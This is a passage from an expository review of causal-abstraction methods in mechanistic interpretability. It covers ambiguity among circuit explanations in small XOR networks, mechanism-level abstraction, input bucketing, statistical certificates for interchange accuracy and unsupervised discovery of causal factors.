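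Geiger and colleagues also write that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were strikingly hard to find, and that even reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the map for the first object in the equality task, but reversible networks learned most of the others, including those for untrained language models. Researchers therefore can't assume that unnatural maps will be too difficult to learn.

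Experiments with linear maps give the predictive standard some support. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating causal variables helped predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question, in cases where other methods could fail. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two limits might be asked in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira instead. There is no obvious reason why a map that had only learned the answers to the original questions would help with such predictions.

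## Small logic and arithmetic networks: several groupings that fit

Restricting the alignment map rules out the most absurd matches between networks and algorithms, but more than one explanation may still fit the same network. Networks that compute a single logical function are good for checking this, because a computer can test every candidate explanation and count those that fit.

### Counting the explanations of one network

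In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) on Boolean functions such as exclusive or (XOR). They searched for explanations in two ways.

One search started from the network, looking first for circuits (parts that give the right answers without the rest) and then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In one XOR network, 85 circuits gave perfect answers, with an average of about 536 readings each and 45,543 explanations in total. The other search started from candidate algorithms and used causal tests to look for places in the network that implement them. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match several different places.

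The total of 45,543 may overstate the disagreement, since two explanations might differ only in whether a neuron's high value counts as true or false. But real disagreements are easy to construct. Suppose an XOR network has four hidden neurons:

$$a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad c = x_1 + x_2, \quad d = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Its output is $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 c - d$, and it answers "yes" if the output is above ¼.

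| Inputs | $a, b, c, d$ | Whole network | Only $a$ and $b$ | Only $c$ and $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either half of the network gives the correct output for every input without the other, so two researchers could each find a perfect circuit and explain the network differently. One who found $a$ and $b$ would report that it checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", while one who found $c$ and $d$ would report that it checks for "at least one" and "both".

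Interchange interventions on the whole network rule out both accounts. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping $a$ should change the output to "no", but it stays "yes" because $c$ still contributes ½. The same test fails for $c$ because $a$ still contributes ½.

Swaps don't always narrow the choice to one grouping either. In a network with only $c$ and $d$, we could treat the two neurons as separate variables ("at least one" and "both") or merge them into one variable, the number of inputs that are 1. Both descriptions pass every swap. They are compatible because the second only merges the variables of the first, but a researcher still has to choose which to report.

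### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is to predict and control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. If understanding requires a single correct explanation, researchers need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues also point to a proposed framework that judges an explanation by several criteria together.

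The pragmatic answer is reasonable only if "predict" includes predicting the effects of interventions. Anyone who wants to edit the network in the XOR example needs to know which of the two circuits is right, because they give the same output on every input but predict different results when $a$ is set to zero. The account based on $a$ and $b$ predicts a wrong answer on (1, 0), whereas the other predicts no change.

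Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without specifying what that explanation is. They make a variant of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks use the same algorithm, neither should be reliably closer. Their score, congruity, is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

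They tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflects how similar different solutions are.

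On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. These scores are weaker evidence than the result on hand-written solutions, because models from one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The method also requires identifying the components that don't matter, and if several circuits are equally good, as in the XOR network, there are several ways to do that.

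### Two inputs that are always equal

Even after a researcher has chosen a high-level model, there may be more than one way to map it onto the network. *A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a very simple example. The low-level model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$.

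$Y_2$ corresponds to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to the output, but $Y_1$ could correspond to either input. Both choices pass if the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| $X_1, X_2$ | Actual output | Prediction if $Y_1 = X_1$ | Prediction if $Y_1 = X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Interventions on $Y_2$ don't distinguish the two versions, because both correctly predict that holding $X_3$ at 1 makes the output 1 whatever the inputs are. The version with $Y_1 = X_2$ is therefore a valid abstraction on the permitted inputs, although it has the wrong input as the cause.

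Some readers replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. One sketched how to build, for any finite set of inputs, a second low-level model that behaves identically on that set and differently outside it. Another suggested adding the condition "$X_1 = X_2$" to the high-level model. The post's author accepts that the condition makes the predictions correct, but denies that it makes the explanation good. On this view, a mechanistic explanation should identify what produces the behavior, even on inputs where another explanation would make the same predictions.

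The puzzle depends on which interventions we allow. If an experimenter may set $X_2$ to 1 while $X_1$ stays at 0, the output stays at 0 and the wrong version fails. The post rules this out by allowing only interventions on intermediate variables, and suggests that readers may treat the two inputs as a single variable with two values. But then "the value of $X_1$" and "the value of $X_2$" are the same function of that variable, so the two versions are the same abstraction under different names. The formal definition isn't wrong about this restricted model, but the model can't express the difference that interests us.

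In practice, the lesson is to include tests that separate properties which usually occur together, as RAVEL's questions about other attributes do.

### Matching each mechanism

Ordinary causal abstraction compares the values that two models produce after an intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, by Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, proposes a stricter relation, called mechanism-level abstraction, that also compares the rules the models use to compute those values.

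For each high-level variable $X$, there must be a piece of the low-level model that computes $X$'s group from the groups of $X$'s parents and from nothing else. Let $p$ be the values of the parents' groups, $\ell_X$ the function that this piece computes, and $c_X$ the high-level rule for $X$. The two must agree after translation:

$$c_X\big(\tau_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)}(p)\big) = \tau_X\big(\ell_X(p)\big).$$

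The pieces must also fit together in the same way as the high-level rules, including when someone intervenes on one of the variables.

Lorenz and Tull prove that whether a constructive abstraction meets this standard depends only on how the groups are connected. For a deterministic model such as a neural network, every path from another variable's group to $X$'s group must pass through the group of one of $X$'s parents.

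For example, suppose the adding network has an extra neuron that copies the first digit, $x$, and has no effect on the output. If we put this neuron in the group for $w$, which holds the third digit, and the state map ignores it, the result is still a constructive abstraction. But there is now a path from $x$ into the group for $w$, although $x$ is not a parent of $w$, so the abstraction no longer works at the level of mechanisms. Moving the neuron to the leftover group fixes this.

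Models with random variables need a stronger condition. Suppose a leftover variable $Z$ depends on $W$, and both $X$ and $Y$ depend on $Z$. A high-level model without $Z$ has separate rules for computing $X$ and $Y$ from $W$. If $Z$ is deterministic, each rule can calculate $Z$ itself and get the same value. But if $Z$ involves chance, the two calculations could give different values, and the high-level model would miss the connection between $X$ and $Y$ that comes from sharing $Z$.

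The stricter standard does help with the toy network where swapping along a misleading direction gave perfect scores. If that direction is the only variable between input and output, $x$ can still reach the output through the other coordinates, so the match fails at the level of mechanisms. The neuron $h_3$, which normally carries $x$, meets the standard because $h_1$ doesn't affect the output and $x$ doesn't affect $h_2$.

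The standard would probably also reject nearly all correct variables in trained networks. Almost every weight in such a network is nonzero, so the input nearly always has some path to the output through neurons outside the group, even if that path's effect is tiny. A usable version would need to discount weak connections. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions meet their condition.

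The standard also doesn't solve the forum puzzle. With both inputs in the group for $Y_1$, every path goes through the right groups, and the rules agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1) whichever input $Y_1$ stands for. If all four input pairs are allowed, the ordinary definition already rules out the wrong version.

### Descriptions that hold for some inputs

A high-level model may also be right about some inputs and wrong about others, in which case different models could each describe part of a network's behaviour. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) proposed combining several causal models for this reason. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which a given model works and use the result to improve it. Their procedure has four steps:

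1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's own mistakes don't count against the high-level model.
2. Find a candidate group for a high-level variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Swap the group between every pair of inputs and connect two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Then look for large sets of inputs, or "buckets", in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
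4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. Its features can be known properties of the input or features from a sparse autoencoder.

The third step relaxes the search for fully consistent subsets that Geiger and colleagues used on BERT in 2021. It allows a few failures so that one bad pair doesn't break up a large bucket. The fourth step is new, and it matters because a bucket found among a few hundred inputs could have arisen by chance.

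In their main example, a version of GPT-2 small learned to compute a logical formula from six input tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$. The parts of the formula are

$$p = (t_2 \neq t_4), \qquad q = (t_0 \neq t_5), \qquad r = (t_1 = t_3),$$

and the answer is $(p \text{ and } q) \text{ or } r$. The model was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues began with a high-level model containing only the final answer and found a location in layer 7 where swapping one direction gave an IIA of about 0.78.

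Bucketing showed why the score was neither high nor at chance. In the main bucket, "$p$ and $q$" was nearly always false, and in the other it was nearly always true. This is what we would expect if the location carries only $r$. Write $c$ for "$p$ and $q$". Swapping in the source's $r$ leaves the base's $c$ unchanged, whereas the high-level model predicts the source's whole answer:

| $c$ in the base | $c$ in the source | Answer after swapping $r$ | Predicted answer |
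|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | The source's $r$ | The source's $r$ |
| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | The source's $r$ | True |
| True | False | True | The source's $r$ |

Swaps within a bucket always succeed, and swaps between buckets succeed only if the source's $r$ is true. Since $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each true half the time, $c$ is true a quarter of the time, and 3/8 of all swaps are between buckets. Half of those fail, so a location that carried exactly $r$ would have an IIA of about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

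The researchers therefore added $c$ to the high-level model. DAS found an almost perfect match for it at another position and a weaker one in layer 5. Bucketing the weaker match separated inputs by the value of $p$, so they also added $p$ and $q$. They had then recovered the whole formula, starting from only the answer.

They conclude that the model computes $(p \text{ and } q) \text{ or } r$ rather than the equivalent $(p \text{ or } r) \text{ and } (q \text{ or } r)$. The good match for $c$ supports this, since $c$ appears only in the first formula. But they report searching only for the first formula's variables. A search for "$p$ or $r$" and "$q$ or $r$" would test the alternative directly, and the XOR example shows that a network can contain both.

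In the bucket where $c$ is true, the answer is always true, so the high-level model never predicts a change, and even a neuron with no effect on the output would pass every swap. The perfect score in that bucket is therefore not evidence of what the location carries, which has to be judged by comparing scores between buckets.

The same problem is more serious in their experiment on city languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Multi-task DAS found a language subspace with an IIA of only 14%, but bucketing found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. A subspace with no effect would score as high within a group of cities that share a language, so these buckets aren't regions where the network has a working language variable. Li and colleagues recognise that the subspace fails when the languages differ and conclude that it has lost most of the information about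 language.

In the other experiment, Gemma-2-2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The high-level variable was the position of the statement the question was about. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions, but the variable worked well for the first three positions and the last one. IIA was 90% on inputs selected by position alone, and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier using autoencoder features. Swaps between those positions should change the answer, so this experiment avoids the previous one's problem, and the variable is real for part of the inputs.

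### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers who try several groups and inspect the results as they come in may stop when a score happens to look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers statistical guarantees that account for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score should cover. IIA then has a definite true value, and the tested pairs provide an estimate of it.

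If the researcher fixes the number of pairs $n$ in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. With 1,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 90% means a true value between about 86% and 94%.

This guarantee doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping times, giving the $n$th check a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the researcher can stop at any time. This makes the interval wider, about 9.5 points either way after 1,000 pairs.

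Asiaee also uses a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible true value, the method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the value is wrong. It rejects the value if the gambler multiplies the starting money by 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the value is right. When nearly all the swaps succeed, gamblers betting against values that are too low make money quickly, so the method needs far fewer tests.

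Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level model was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true agreement was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the chance of a swap was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Each figure measures agreement over a different set of interventions, so neither is the smaller network's overall accuracy.

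The method also lets a researcher concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Weighting the results corrects for how often each swap was chosen, so the estimate still refers to the original set. A researcher who tests $K$ groups and reports the best can correct for this simply by using $\delta/K$ for each.

Multiple explanations can fit even when the intervals are narrow. Asiaee tested five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. Asiaee copied each circuit's activations into a run on an altered prompt and scored the circuit by the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that this restored. All five scored between 0.96 and 0.97, and the betting method established that each was above 0.90 after at most 118 tests. The certificate makes each score trustworthy but doesn't show which circuit is the right description.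 Asiaee says the method addresses estimation, not whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure.

### Learning the groups without a hypothesis

All of these methods test a proposed high-level model, even if they later improve it. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead try to learn the variables and their groups directly from low-level measurements. To make this problem solvable, they assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Zaghw and colleagues studied a different problem, how to preserve groups that are already known.

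Let $A$ be a table of zeros and ones with $A_{ij} = 1$ if variable $X_i$ directly influences $X_j$. The table $Q$ records which variables feed each factor, and $R$ records which variables each factor feeds. $X_i$ influences $X_j$ if at least one factor connects them, so

$$A = Q \diamond R^{\top}, \qquad A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k} \big(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\bigvee$ means "or" over all the factors. The diamond works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that 1 + 1 counts as 1. The graph is "low-rank" because there are fewer factors than variables.

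As a small example, let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be neurons in one layer and $X_4$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ neurons in the next. Factor $Z_1$ reads $X_1$ and $X_2$ and feeds $X_4$ and $X_5$. Factor $Z_2$ reads $X_2$ and $X_3$ and feeds $X_5$ and $X_6$. Leaving out the parts of the tables that are all zero, we get

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \diamond \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

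The rows on the left are $X_1$ to $X_3$ and the columns are $X_4$ to $X_6$. The middle entry is 1 because $X_2$ influences $X_5$, in this case through both factors.

When a researcher tries to recover $Q$ and $R$ from $A$ alone, there may be more than one solution. Suppose $X_1$ influences only $X_3$, while $X_2$ influences both $X_3$ and $X_4$. In one solution, one factor combines $X_1$ and $X_2$ to drive $X_3$, and another passes $X_2$ to $X_4$. In the other, one factor passes $X_1$ to $X_3$, and another passes $X_2$ to both $X_3$ and $X_4$. The two solutions group the variables differently but produce the same graph.

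The anchor condition rules out such cases. It requires every factor to have at least one variable that feeds only that factor (an in-anchor) and at least one that receives input only from it (an out-anchor). In the six-neuron example, $X_1$ and $X_4$ are anchors for $Z_1$, and $X_3$ and $X_6$ are anchors for $Z_2$. In the ambiguous example, each solution has a factor that lacks an anchor.

Anchors make the factors visible in $A$. The row for $X_1$ is (1, 1, 0), which lists exactly the neurons that $Z_1$ feeds, and the row for $X_3$ lists those that $Z_2$ feeds. The row for $X_2$ is (1, 1, 1), which contains both of the others, so $X_2$ can't be an in-anchor. In general, in-anchors have the rows that contain no smaller non-zero row, and the same rule applied to columns finds the out-anchors. Saulus and colleagues prove that a factorisation with anchors is unique apart from the order of the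 factors, even if we don't know in advance which variables are anchors.

A constructive abstraction would require every variable connected to a factor to be an anchor. The anchor condition is weaker because it allows neurons like $X_2$ to connect to several factors. This is much more realistic for neural networks, but it limits interventions on individual factors. Fixing $Z_1$ by holding neurons constant generally means holding both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_2$ also affects $Z_2$.

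The paper proves that the model over factors is a uniform transformation of the model over neurons, but the proof covers only interventions that hold neurons at fixed values. In the model over factors, each of these interventions becomes a change to the rules of the factors those neurons feed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher can set one factor without changing the others.

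Recovering the graph also doesn't determine the scale of a factor. Any one-to-one relabelling of its values works equally well if we change the rules of the variables it feeds to match. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and has an out-anchor, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined.

### From simulations to divisibility by six

The method learns $Q$, $R$ and the rules by gradient descent, while penalising cycles in the graph, missing anchors and unnecessary connections. Saulus and colleagues tested it on simulated systems that satisfied the anchor condition, with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They matched each learned factor to a true one and measured the average correlation between the pairs.

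Across 13 settings where theory predicts recovery up to scale, the correlation with the true factors averaged 0.83. With 64 variables and 6 factors, it was 0.93 in one setting, compared with 0.69 after randomly rotating the true factors. With only 16 variables and 3 factors, it was 0.73 in another setting, only slightly higher than the 0.68 after rotation. When all the rules were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, as expected if factors are recoverable only up to relabelling. A measure that allows for non-linear relabelling gave 0.79 with 64 variables.

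The method can find factors that really exist, but not reliably. The researchers gave it the true number of factors and report that results varied considerably between examples.

To test the method on real networks, the researchers trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers applied the method to the activations of all 96 hidden neurons to find three factors. They compared these factors with divisibility by 2, 3 and 6 and with the sum of the digits, using divisibility by unrelated primes such as 5, 7 and 11 as controls.

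The measure that allows for relabelling averaged 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the controls. One factor had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. This is good evidence that the method found a direction related to evenness in all or most of the networks.

The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker. Its score was 0.32, but divisibility by 3 and by 6 are correlated at about 0.63, because every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3. A factor that tracked only the network's final answer would therefore score higher than 0.32. Comparison with the controls doesn't rule out such a factor. Divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 is practically unrelated to divisibility by 6, so any factor that tracked the answer would easily beat the controls.

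The experiment also doesn't satisfy the conditions of the theorem. The proof assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several measured ones, but the digits influence many first-layer neurons and were not among the 96 measurements. It also assumes faithfulness, which deterministic networks generally violate because once we know the whole first layer, a second-layer neuron can't vary, so it appears independent of the neurons it influences. And nobody knows whether these networks have three factors with anchors.

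The result therefore confirms that the method can find interpretable quantities in a small network, but it barely tests whether those quantities form a causal abstraction. A proper test would require changing a factor in the network and checking whether its answer changes as predicted. Saulus and colleagues leave such steering experiments to future work.
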